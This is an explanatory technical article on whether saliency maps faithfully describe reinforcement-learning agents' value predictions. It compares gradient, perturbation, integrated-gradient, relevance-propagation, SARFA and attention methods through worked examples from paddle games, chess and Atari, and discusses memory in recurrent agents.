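# Faithfulness of Saliency Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents' Value Predictions

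## Value predictions, saliency maps and what faithfulness means

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error from rewards. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and collects a reward, which is a number and may be zero. Many agents include a neural network with an output that predicts how much reward the agent will still receive. Researchers often use a saliency map to find out what that prediction depends on. This is a heat map laid over the input image, and its bright patches mark the areas that supposedly matter to the prediction. How much to trust the map depends on which output it describes and what people conclude from it.

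A made-up paddle game is enough to define the terms. A ball bounces around a court, and the player slides a paddle left or right along the bottom edge. The player earns one point each time the paddle returns the ball. The episode ends when the player misses or reaches 20 points, and a counter in the corner of the screen shows the score.

### States, returns and values

OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the basic concepts, distinguishes the state, which is a complete description of the world at one moment, from an observation, which may leave things out. In the paddle game, the state consists of the positions of the ball and paddle, the ball's speed and direction, and the score. A single frame of the screen is an observation because it shows all of this except the ball's speed and direction. The policy, π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and π(a|s) is the probability that the agent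 takes action a in state s.

The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode. Usually a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

If the next five rewards are 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1 and the episode then ends, the undiscounted return is 2. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the return is 0.81 + 0.66, or about 1.47.

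Nobody knows the return in advance, so agents work with its expected value. Three quantities matter here, and all of them assume that the agent follows its policy π from then on:

- V(s) = E[G₀ | s₀ = s], the value of a state, is the expected return from state s.
- Q(s, a) = E[G₀ | s₀ = s, a₀ = a], the value of an action, is the expected return if the agent first takes action a, whether or not the policy would have picked it.
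- A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), the advantage, is how much better action a is than the state's value.

The value of a state is also the average of its action values, weighted by how often the policy picks each one. Suppose Q(left) is 10, Q(right) is 9, and the policy goes left 80 percent of the time and right otherwise. The state's value V is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8. The advantage of left is 10 − 9.8 = 0.2, and the advantage of right is 9 − 9.8 = −0.8.

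Under these definitions, value depends on the agent. The same position has a higher value for a skilled agent than for a clumsy one, because the skilled agent will go on to collect more reward. The network's output is only an estimate of V or Q, learned from experience, and it may be wrong. A value saliency map describes that estimate, so it can correctly show what a prediction depends on even when the prediction is bad.

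### Where the action comes from

A deep Q-network (DQN) outputs one Q-value for each available action. In *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) explain that at each step it takes the action with the highest Q-value, argmaxₐ Q(s, a). The value predictions therefore determine behavior directly, but only through their differences, so adding 3 to every Q-value would not change the agent's action.

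The other common design is the actor-critic. One output, the actor, gives the probabilities of the actions, and another, the critic, predicts value, usually V. Sutton and Barto (2018) explain in *Reinforcement Learning* that the value function helps such an agent learn its policy, but the agent does not need it to select an action. During training, the update makes the actor more likely to repeat an action that led to more reward than the critic predicted, and less likely to repeat one that led to less. After training, an engineer could delete the critic's output without changing how the agent plays.

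The actor's and critic's outputs are still related. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses advantage estimates to guide the actor's training, as one of the most widely adopted algorithms in practice. Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, trained PPO agents on video games. In these agents, the actor and critic share the layers that process the image and separate only near the end. A change to the image can therefore change both outputs at once, without either output causing the change in the other.

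An agent also needs memory when a single observation leaves out something that matters. A frame of the paddle game shows where the ball is but not which way it is going, and Hausknecht and Stone make the same point about the Atari game Pong. The standard DQN takes the last four frames together, so it can infer the ball's direction but has no information from earlier frames. A recurrent network instead carries a hidden state, a list of numbers that it recomputes at every step from the previous hidden state and the new observation: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ). A common type is the LSTM (long short-term memory), whose gates control what its memory cells keep and discard. Hausknecht and Stone put an LSTM layer into a DQN and tested it on a version of Pong that blacked out each frame with probability one half. The network received one frame at a time, so no single input showed motion, but it still played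 well. The value prediction of such an agent depends on everything that has shaped hₜ, and a saliency map of the current frame covers only part of that.

### Saliency, plausibility and faithfulness

An attribution scores each part of the input for its share in, or influence on, one output of the network. A saliency map shows these scores as a heat map over the input image. Some methods compute the scores from gradients, while perturbation methods blur or black out a patch of the image and measure how the output changes. Value saliency explains the value prediction, and action saliency explains the choice of action.

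Explanations of value predictions are easy to confuse with explanations of actions, partly because most of the field is interested in behavior. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they set out to explain the agent's policy, a sequence of interactions, or a single action. It has no category for value predictions. Using a saliency map of a value prediction to explain an action assumes that the value is related to the action. There has been little pressure to check this assumption because, according to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), saliency maps of these agents have served mainly as an exploratory tool.

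The standard terms for evaluating explanations come from research on language. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights because they could trust the answers that came with highlighted words, but they would learn nothing about how the system reached those answers. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to keep human judgment out of tests of faithfulness, since a person who could tell whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and would not need the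 explanation.

For a value prediction, "reasoning process" has the narrower meaning of what the value output depends on, and a value saliency map is faithful to the degree that it reflects this. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a yes-or-no verdict is unproductive, since every explanation simplifies and someone will always find an input on which it fails. They propose asking instead how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or within a given region of inputs. In the paddle game, a method's maps might be fairly faithful on ordinary mid-game frames and much less so on the frame before a miss.

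Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, break faithfulness into two conditions that researchers can check. The first is agreement, which requires the explanation's scores to predict, within a stated tolerance, how much the output changes when someone intervenes on the input. The second is validity, which requires training to have prepared the network for the altered inputs. Madsen and colleagues built a language model to meet both conditions, but an ordinary game-playing agent will often fail the second. Its training included no screens with a black rectangle where the game score should be, so its response to one may reflect the unfamiliar image more than the missing score. Researchers have not agreed on how to solve such problems. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still treats faithfulness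 as an open validation problem, because researchers can only approach it through proxies that rest on different assumptions.

### Three questions about one map

A saliency map is faithful if it correctly describes the value output, a single number inside the agent. Faithfulness does not depend on whether that number is accurate or whether the agent uses it.

In a DQN, the value output affects the action through the differences between Q-values. In a trained actor-critic, the critic's output has no direct effect on the action. The two can be linked only through layers that the actor and critic share, or through the critic's influence on the actor during training. A saliency map of the value output cannot show whether such a link exists in a given case.

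A saliency map can correctly show which pixels affect a value prediction and still lead people to false conclusions about the agent. People usually infer more than the pixels' effect on the number. They see a bright patch on the ball and conclude that the agent is tracking the ball, or that it has learned that a miss ends the game. But the same patch would appear if the network responded to any small white shape in the lower half of the screen. Madsen and colleagues make a similar distinction between causal and semantic faithfulness. Their example is an internal variable labeled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The attribution may correctly predict the effect of changing the variable even though the label misdescribes what the variable represents.

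### The score and the ball

Suppose a DQN is playing the earlier paddle game with the score at 8. Q(left) is 10 and Q(right) is 9, so the agent goes left. We can then black out one thing at a time and read off the new values.

| Screen | Q(left) | Q(right) | Top value | Fall in top value | Q(left) − Q(right) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10 | 9 | 10 | – | 1 | left |
| Score hidden | 6 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 1 | left |
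| Ball hidden | 9.4 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 | right |

A saliency map of the top value makes the score counter ten times as bright as the ball, or a hundred times if the method squares the changes, as some do. The map describes the value prediction correctly, because the network uses the score to estimate how many points are left to win, and hiding it lowers the forecast by 4. But hiding the score lowers the values of both actions equally, so the agent still goes left. Hiding the ball barely changes the top value but reverses the decision. Someone who read the map as an explanation of why the agent went left would wrongly attribute the choice to the score counter.

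The averaging in V can make this worse. If an actor-critic agent has the same action values and a policy that goes left and right equally often, its V is 9.5 with the ball on the screen. Hiding the ball while keeping the policy fixed leaves V at 9.5, because one action's value falls by as much as the other's rises. A perfectly faithful map of that prediction would not highlight the ball.

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) give a similar real example in *Explain Your Move*. In one chess position, the engine Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's own queen plays no part in the tactic, but removing it lowers the value of every move by roughly the same amount. Saliency methods that track V, or the Q-value of the chosen move alone, therefore mark the queen as important. Puri and colleagues designed their method to discount changes that affect all moves about equally.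 They tested it by giving chess puzzles to forty players, who solved 57 percent with no map, 72 percent with the new maps and 41 percent with maps from an older method that uses changes in value and in the policy as a whole. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, these figures measure whether the maps are useful, not whether they are faithful. The older maps may have described the engine's evaluation quite well and still misled players who took them as hints about the move.

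*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) includes a saliency map that highlights the displayed score. A dueling network computes its Q-values from two internal streams, one for the state's value and one for the advantages of the actions, so each can have its own map. In the driving game Enduro, the value map highlighted the road, the horizon where new cars appear, and the score. The advantage map stayed nearly blank on an empty road and lit up when a car was immediately in front. These are only two moments from one game, which the researchers picked as illustrations, but they show the same split as the table above.

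Trumpp and colleagues computed gradient maps for the value and the policy of the same agents on the space shooter Starpilot, then measured the share of pixels below a brightness threshold. In one of their two network designs, that share rose from about 0.72 to 0.82 for the policy as image resolution increased, and the bright areas concentrated on the agent's ship, nearby enemies and projectiles. The value maps stayed spread over much of the scene at every resolution. In the other design, the policy maps stayed diffuse too, so the contrast between narrow policy maps and broad value maps does not always hold. Trumpp and colleagues expected broad value maps because V sums up the whole situation. That explanation is plausible, but a noisy gradient would also produce a broad map, and counting pixels cannot show which is the cause.

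There is also reason to expect value and action to depend on different features in some games, whatever the method. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) deals with games that generate a new level for each episode and show the agent only part of it. A long level and a short one can require the same first action but offer different amounts of reward. To predict the return accurately, the network has to use features that identify the level, such as its background, which the best policy doesn't need. A value map that highlights the background in such a game may therefore be faithful even if it looks wrong.

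Different claims about a saliency map require different kinds of evidence. Mathematical theory can establish what an attribution method guarantees about the value output and where it guarantees nothing. Altering the input to the frozen network and recording the response shows whether a map describes the value prediction, and also provides evidence about the action if the experimenter records the action output. Changing the game, such as by moving an object or breaking its usual link with reward, is the natural way to test a person's interpretation of a map, because competing interpretations lead to different predictions about the agent's behavior. Editing the agent's internals can show whether the network uses a feature as people suppose, and whether the value and the action both depend on it. Replaying whole episodes with chosen steps altered measures the reward the agent actually collects,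 so it tests claims about which moments and actions mattered, but it cannot show on its own that a map describes the value output.

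## How a value prediction is attributed to one frame

Attribution methods differ in how they divide a single value prediction among the thousands of pixels in a frame. Some use gradients, some perturb the input, and others trace the prediction back through the network's layers. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every such method makes assumptions. Each needs a rule for what a missing feature looks like or for how to divide credit, and different rules can give different maps of the same prediction even when the calculations are correct.

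In the formulas below, x is the frame or stack of frames that the network receives, xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, and V(x) is the value prediction. The formulas also work for other outputs, such as the Q-value of one action.

### Gradients

The gradient ∂V/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the prediction changes as pixel i gets brighter and everything else stays the same. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes this rate for every pixel in a single backward pass. A gradient map, or Jacobian map, is therefore the kind of saliency map that requires the least computation.

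*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses gradient saliency maps for Enduro. In the value stream's map, the brightness of pixel i is |∂V̂/∂xᵢ|, where V̂ is the stream's output. In the advantage stream's map, it is |∂Â(x, a*)/∂xᵢ|, where a* is the action with the highest advantage. Each map takes one backward pass. Because of the absolute value, the maps do not show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the output.

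The value stream's output also differs slightly from the state's value. The network combines its two streams as follows, where the mean runs over all actions:

Q(x, a) = V̂(x) + Â(x, a) − mean Â(x, a′)

Without the subtraction, training could move any constant from one stream to the other and leave every Q-value unchanged, so neither stream would have a definite meaning. The subtraction makes V̂ equal the plain average of the Q-values, whereas the true value weights them by the policy. If Q(left) is 10 and Q(right) is 9, the value stream outputs 9.5, but the state value is 10 for an agent that always goes left. The paper acknowledges this mismatch and accepts it in exchange for more stable training. A map of the value stream can therefore be faithful to the stream but describe something slightly different from V.

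Keeping the streams apart still has a clear benefit, because the differences between actions' values can be tiny compared with the values themselves. In the game Seaquest, a trained network without separate streams had an average state value of about 15, while the best action's Q-value exceeded the second best's by about 0.04. Something on the screen that shifts every Q-value by one percent changes them by about 0.15, nearly four times the gap that determines the action. A saliency map of the chosen action's Q-value can easily show mostly effects that all actions share.

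Using a gradient map assumes that very small changes in brightness reveal what matters. This fails when the prediction has leveled off, because an essential feature can then have a gradient of zero. Gradient maps also tend to look speckled. A common remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the frame many times and averages the gradients. This requires one backward pass per noisy copy. Sarpong and Commey point out that the average of the signed gradients is exactly the gradient of a smoothed version of the network. If the researcher takes absolute values before averaging, the result is no longer the gradient of any smoothed network.

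### Blurring a patch

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found gradient maps of game-playing agents generally poor and proposed blurring the frame instead. They argued that following the gradient usually leads away from realistic images, so a gradient map measures the response to changes that have no visual meaning. Their agents were actor-critics with an LSTM and received one 80 × 80 pixel grayscale frame at a time.

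To score the location (i, j), the method first makes a blurred copy A(x) of the whole frame. It then mixes the copy into the original around that location:

x′ = x · (1 − M) + A(x) · M

M is a mask with a value for each pixel. It is close to 1 at (i, j) and fades toward 0 over a distance of several pixels, so the blur is local and has no hard edge. The network then processes x′ in place of the current frame, with all earlier frames unchanged. The critic and the actor each get their own score:

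- Value score: S_V = ½(V − V′)², where V′ is the prediction for the blurred frame.
- Actor score: S_π = ½‖u − u′‖², where u is the list of raw scores, or logits, that the network converts into action probabilities.

Greydanus and colleagues scored every fifth pixel in each direction and enlarged the resulting map to full size. This takes 256 altered frames per map instead of 6,400, and each run of the network gives both the critic's score and the actor's. Their figures show the critic's map in red and the actor's in blue.

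Blurring the ball in Pong makes its position less certain without adding a new object to the screen. Greydanus and colleagues describe the score as an approximate gradient restricted to one meaningful direction, from the sharp patch to the blurred one. They suspected that this restriction makes their maps easier to interpret than ordinary gradient maps. Ease of interpretation makes a map more plausible, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness.

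The method treats blur as a loss of information, but blurring an area of uniform color changes nothing. An empty stretch of the screen therefore scores close to zero even if the prediction depends on it being empty. Puri and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of their own method, which removes pieces from a chessboard and so cannot show that an empty square or an open file was important.

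Squaring the change also discards its sign. Suppose V is 10, hiding an enemy raises it to 12, and hiding a bonus item lowers it to 8. Both objects get a score of ½ × 2² = 2 and look equally bright, although the enemy's presence lowers V and the bonus item's presence raises it. A viewer has to guess which is which from the rules of the game.

The actor score S_π has a different weakness because it increases when the same amount is added to every logit, even though the action probabilities don't change. In a game with six actions, a patch that raises each logit by 1 gets a score of 3 without affecting the agent's behavior. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities did, but the resulting actor maps can highlight parts of the frame that don't influence the action.

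### Hiding patches and objects

Occlusion is simpler than blurring. It covers a patch p with a fixed color and records the signed change:

S(p) = V(x) − V(x with p covered)

A positive score means that removing the patch lowered the prediction. The network has to run once for each position of the patch, so finer maps take longer to compute. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, timed several methods on one graphics card. Black patches of a single pixel took about 11 seconds per map, and patches two pixels wide took 2.8 seconds. The blur of Greydanus and colleagues took about 23 seconds with a radius of one pixel and 5.8 seconds with a radius of two. At these speeds, mapping every frame of a long episode takes hours.

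Occlusion relies on the chosen color representing the absence of an object. Black is reasonable in most Atari games because the background is nearly black, so covering an object nearly deletes it. A gray square on a black screen adds a new object with four edges, and the network may respond to the square rather than to the absence of the original object.

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, hid whole objects. Their program slides a small template picture of each type of object across the frame to find matches. It then paints over one object at a time with the background color and computes

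w = Q(x, a) − Q(x without the object, a)

where a is the action the agent chose. If w is positive, Iyer and colleagues call the object "good," because the expected reward falls without it. If w is negative, they call it "bad." They put the cost at 2k runs of the network for k objects, though k + 1 would do, since the original frame needs only one run.

Their example from Ms. Pac-Man shows a vague cloud in the gradient map and clearly outlined objects in the object map. Part of that clarity comes from the templates. Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018) explain in a companion paper, *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that they made the templates by hand for each game. Anything without a template, such as the shape of a corridor, gets no score, so the map could not show that the network relied on it.

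Iyer and colleagues also present the maps as explanations of why the agent acted. But w tracks only the chosen action's value, so it also marks objects that change every action's value equally, like the white queen in the earlier chess position. A test with forty people measured how readable the maps are. Participants judged whether a set of object maps belonged to a short video of the game, and were right 61 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing.

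### Two exits

Gradients and hiding one thing at a time share a blind spot that a small example makes plain. An agent is in a room with two exits. Reaching either one earns a reward of 1, and the agent can always reach any exit that is open. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 when the corresponding exit appears on the screen and 0 when it does not, with values in between for a faded image. The network's prediction is

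V = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

Both exits are visible, so x₁ = x₂ = 1 and V = 1. The sum x₁ + x₂ is 2, well above the cap, so fading either exit slightly doesn't change V, and both gradients are 0. Hiding the first exit leaves V = min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, and hiding the second gives the same result, so occlusion and object masking also score both exits at 0, whether or not the score is squared.

These zeros correctly measure the effect of removing either exit alone. But it would be wrong to conclude from them that the prediction does not depend on the exits, because hiding both lowers it from 1 to 0. Puri and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method, which also scores features separately and so ignores how they depend on one another.

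One solution is to hide many things at once, in many combinations. RISE, short for randomized input sampling for explanation, does this with N random masks. Each begins as a coarse grid in which every cell is 1 (visible) with probability p and 0 (hidden) otherwise, and the program enlarges it smoothly to the size of the frame. The score of pixel i is

S(i) = 1/(pN) · Σₙ V(x · Mₙ) · Mₙ(i)

The RISE score of pixel i is roughly the average prediction over the masks that leave that pixel visible. With p = ½ and independent masking of the two exits, an exit's score is 1, because V is always 1 when that exit is visible. A bare wall pixel scores 0.75, because both exits are hidden in a quarter of the masks. RISE therefore detects the exits, but since irrelevant pixels do not score zero, only the difference of 0.25 is informative.

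RISE runs the network hundreds or thousands of times for each saliency map. Huber and colleagues measured about 5 seconds per map with 3,000 masks. RISE also relies on the network's predictions for frames with large parts of the screen blacked out, which are unlike anything the agent encountered in training.

LIME, which stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, also hides random combinations, but it first divides the frame into irregular regions of similar pixels. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

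V ≈ φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + …

Here zₖ is 1 if region k is visible and 0 if not. The fitted φₖ are the scores. If each exit is one region and all four combinations count equally, the best fit gives each exit 0.5 and sets φ₀ to 0.25. The formula then predicts 1.25 with both exits visible, but the real value is 1. No sum of separate contributions can exactly reproduce a value that depends on at least one exit being visible. LIME also depends on how the program divides the frame, since every pixel in a region gets the same score. In the tests by Huber and colleagues, some settings took more than 30 seconds per map.

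### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients need no random masks. The method starts from a baseline input x′ that stands for missing information, often a black frame, and changes it gradually into the real frame. Along the way it adds up the gradient of each pixel:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂V/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real frame. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps and calculates one gradient per step.

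In the two-exits example with a baseline of (0, 0), both exits fade in together, so x₁ = x₂ = α and V = min(1, 2α). Each gradient is 1 until α reaches ½, then 0 because the prediction is capped at 1. Each gradient therefore integrates to ½, which is the score each exit gets. Shapley values give the same split here.

The two scores add up to 1, the difference between the predictions for the real frame and the baseline. This property, called completeness, always holds for a differentiable network. At each small step along the path, the change in V is the sum over pixels of the gradient times the change in that pixel. Adding up the steps gives the total change in V, and each pixel's integrated gradient is its contribution to that total.

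The attribution still depends on the baseline. If the baseline is (1, 0), where the first exit is already visible, the prediction is 1 along the whole path and both exits get 0. This baseline compares the frame with a room that has one exit, while the zero baseline compares it with a room that has none. Both calculations are valid, but a saliency map is hard to interpret if its baseline isn't given.

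With a black baseline, a pixel that is already black in the game frame has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0, so its score is exactly zero however much the network relies on it. The map can never highlight a black gap in a wall, for example. Completeness also means that the scores sum to V(x) − V(x′), and the network may predict almost any value for a black screen. If V is 10 for the real frame and 7 for a black one, the map divides up only the remaining 3. Sarpong and Commey describe alternatives that each change what counts as "missing", including a blurred frame, the average frame, and an average over many real frames used as baselines.

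### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes the whole prediction at the output and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit divides the relevance it receives among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ, with zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ

Here xᵢ is the activation of unit i, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to unit j in the next layer. The relevance in each layer adds up to the same total, so the pixel scores sum to V(x). A single backward pass computes all the scores. The denominator can come close to zero, so a common version of the rule adds a small constant ε to it. Other versions give extra weight to positive contributions.

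LRP assumes that the rule for dividing relevance corresponds to how the network uses its inputs. The rule works on the network's wiring, so two networks that always give the same predictions can get different maps. The exits show how. Let ReLU(u) be u when u is positive and 0 otherwise. Two small networks can both compute min(1, x₁ + x₂):

- Network A: ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- Network B: 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

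When both exits are visible, the two hidden units of network A output 2 and 1 and receive relevance of 2 and −1. If constants get no share, each exit receives half of each amount, for a total of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. In network B, the hidden unit outputs 0 and has no relevance to distribute, so each exit gets 0 and the whole prediction is attributed to the constant 1. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline give each exit 0.5 in both networks, because they depend only on the predictions.

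### From a hidden layer to the value

Even when pixel scores keep their sign, it is hard to tell from them which things on the screen raise the predicted value and which lower it. An enemy covers dozens of pixels, and some may have positive scores while their neighbors have negative ones. In a convolutional network, which processes images with small filters, each hidden layer has larger units called channels. Each channel is a grid that records how strongly one pattern appears at each place on the screen.

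Let h(x) be the activations of such a layer and F the rest of the network, up to the value output, so that V(x) = F(h(x)). Integrated gradients then apply to h instead of to the pixels:

φ = h(x) · ∫₀¹ ∇F(αh(x)) dα

The result is one signed score for each channel at each position, and the scores add up to V(x) − F(0). If F(0) is 5 and the prediction V(x) is 6, the scores add up to 1. For example, a channel that responds to bonus items may contribute +2 and one that responds to enemies −1. The map can show where on the screen the bonus items raise the predicted value and where the enemies lower it. The value score of Greydanus and colleagues would show both places as bright patches, without the signs.

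This method takes less computation per step than integrated gradients on pixels, because each gradient passes through only the upper part of the network. Its baseline is harder to picture, because F(0) is the prediction when every channel in the layer is zero, and there may be no frame that produces this state. Researchers also have to label the channels, usually by looking at the frames in which they respond most strongly.

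Grad-CAM, a more common technique that Saulières describes for explaining agents, also works from a hidden layer. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each channel to get a weight for that channel, adds up the channels with these weights, and sets every negative result to zero. When the output is a value prediction, that last step removes from the explanation the parts of the frame that lowered the predicted value.

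### SARFA and the chosen action

Puri and colleagues designed SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution) to explain an action instead of a value. It starts, like the other perturbation methods, by hiding a feature and recording the new Q-values. Let â be the action the agent chose, s the original state and s′ the altered one. The softmax function turns the Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

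P(s, â) = exp(Q(s, â)) / Σₐ exp(Q(s, a))

The drop in the chosen action's share, Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â), measures whether the feature supported this action in particular.

A second quantity checks whether hiding the feature mainly rearranged the other actions. SARFA computes the shares again without â and measures how far they moved with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It then sets K = 1/(1 + D), which is 1 if the other actions kept their relative shares and falls toward 0 if they did not. In the chess position with the bishop move, removing a black pawn made a different bishop move more attractive and left the value of the chosen one alone. A low K keeps such a pawn out of the map. The final score combines the two quantities as a harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low:

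S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

SARFA should miss any feature that raises or lowers all actions alike. Adding a constant c to every Q-value multiplies each term exp(Q) by the same factor exp(c), which cancels in the fraction. The shares stay the same, Δp is 0, and so is S. The frame from the paddle game, where hiding the score counter lowered both Q-values by 4 and hiding the ball reversed the decision, illustrates this:

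| Score | Score counter | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in Q(left) | 4 | 0.6 |
| ½ × (fall in top value)² | 8 | 0.08 |
| SARFA | 0 | 0.44 |

Going left has a share of 0.73 on the complete screen and when the score is hidden, but only 0.45 without the ball. With only two actions, K is always 1. SARFA thus reverses the ranking of the other two methods, which is correct for explaining why the agent went left. As a map of the value prediction, SARFA's result would be badly unfaithful because it leaves out the score, the feature with the largest effect.

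The softmax makes SARFA's scores depend on the scale of the rewards. With a gap between the top two actions of 0.04, as in Seaquest, their shares are about 0.51 and 0.49 if all other actions are ignored. Hiding an object that reverses the gap changes the chosen action's share by only 0.02. If all rewards were multiplied by 100, the same reversal would change the share far more, although the agent's choices would be identical. SARFA also has the problems of whatever method it uses to hide features. Puri and colleagues note that hiding features can create impossible states, such as a game of Pong without a paddle, and they had to exclude the kings in chess for this reason.

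### Attention built into the network

Some agents produce a saliency map as they play. In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) inserted an attention module after the convolutional layers. The module computes a weight for each position in those layers' output and multiplies the features there by it. The map is drawn by brightening the whole area of the screen that feeds into each position according to that position's weight. This requires no extra runs of the network, but the agent must be trained with the module from the start. On six Atari games, one version scored about as well as a standard agent, while a version with sharper maps scored lower.

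The weight shows how much of the signal passes through the module, but not what later layers do with it or whether it affects the value prediction, the action or neither. Sarpong and Commey add that in transformers, the networks behind language models, quite different attention weights can lead to nearly the same prediction. Nikulin and colleagues evaluated their maps against the eye movements of human players. Agreement with human gaze makes a map more plausible, but an agent need not rely on what people look at.

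### How researchers interpreted critic maps in 2018

Greydanus and colleagues used their blur method to work out the strategies of three agents that played better than humans. They made saliency videos of three episodes, each 2,000 frames long, and described what stood out. Their descriptions illustrate what researchers then believed such maps could reveal.

The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 percent of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. While the agent was preparing this shot, the maps highlighted its own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. After the shot, they highlighted only the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise sequence of moves that exploited a predictable opponent, and that it would not cope well with a different one. But the maps from before the shot show only that blurring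 the ball in a single frame had little effect. The agent had a memory, and its hidden state could have carried the ball's position and direction over from earlier frames, so an agent with a general strategy might produce the same maps.

In Space Invaders, the actor's map was the first to highlight one alien. The critic's map at first still marked the spot where another alien had just been destroyed, then highlighted the same alien as the actor's map shortly before the agent shot it. Greydanus and colleagues interpreted this as aiming, with the critic predicting the reward for a hit. The timing fits that interpretation, but the squared value score cannot confirm it, because an alien is also a threat and the critic's map would be just as bright if the alien lowered the prediction.

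In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Strong agents were known to dig tunnels through the wall, which let the ball reach the space above and destroy many bricks in quick succession. In one frame the critic's map was nearly dark, and 20 frames later it lit up at the far left of the wall and stayed bright there for another 70 frames. Greydanus and colleagues wrote that the agent switches into a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. They also compared agents from different stages of training and found that the critic's map became brighter in the upper left corner as training went on. They took this as a sign that the agent was learning the value of a tunnel.

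The map supports only the claim that the value prediction became sensitive to that part of the screen. The network may recognize a tunnel, or it may have learned that points usually follow when bricks are missing in that corner. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers used saliency maps and found that their explanations were often subjective and impossible to disprove. They turned some of these explanations into predictions they could test by altering the games, and the results did not support the tunneling claim.

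## Attribution through a recurrent network's memory

The methods above explain a value prediction from the network's current input alone. A recurrent agent's prediction also depends on earlier frames, through the hidden state:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ), Vₜ = F(hₜ)

At step t the network has two inputs, the current frame oₜ and the hidden state hₜ₋₁. An attribution method can hold the hidden state fixed and explain only what the current frame contributes, or it can trace the hidden state back through earlier steps and divide the prediction among all the frames o₁ to oₜ. The two approaches can give very different saliency maps for the same prediction.

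### A remembered ball

The blur method of Greydanus and colleagues holds the hidden state fixed, since it alters only the current frame.

A memory that holds a single number shows what this leaves out. Let xₜ be 1 when a bonus item is on the screen and 0 when it is not, and let the network keep a running average:

mₜ = 0.8mₜ₋₁ + 0.2xₜ, Vₜ = 10mₜ

After the item has been visible for a long time, m is 1 and V is 10. Hiding the item in the current frame lowers m to 0.8 and V to 8. Hiding it in every frame lowers V to 0. The current-frame map therefore shows a fifth of the item's effect. If the weights were 0.98 and 0.02, it would show a fiftieth, although the prediction would depend on the item just as much.

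The dark ball on the Pong agent's maps could have the same cause, if the agent already remembered the ball's path. Such a map correctly shows how much the current frame contributes, but it does not show that the prediction does not depend on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues came close to this explanation when they wrote that the ball's movements are deterministic and require little attention to individual frames.

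Still, a recurrent agent may not use its memory at all. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) introduced a way to check this. It rounds a trained network's observations and hidden states to a few discrete values, turning the policy into a small state machine. The policy does not use memory if each observation leads to the same next state whatever the current state, and it does not use the screen if all observations round to the same value. According to *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020), the machine for an Atari Pong agent showed that the agent did not need memory, while the one for Bowling followed a fixed sequence and ignored its observations. These machines describe policies, not value predictions, and the Pong agent was not the one that Greydanus and colleagues studied. But they show that an object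 can be dark on a current-frame map for several reasons.

### Reaching earlier frames

The most direct way to attribute Vₜ to earlier frames is to alter a patch of one, rerun the network from there to the present, and record the change in Vₜ. This takes a lot of computation because each alteration requires recomputing all the hidden states after it. With 256 locations per frame, mapping each of the previous 100 frames takes about 1.3 million network steps.

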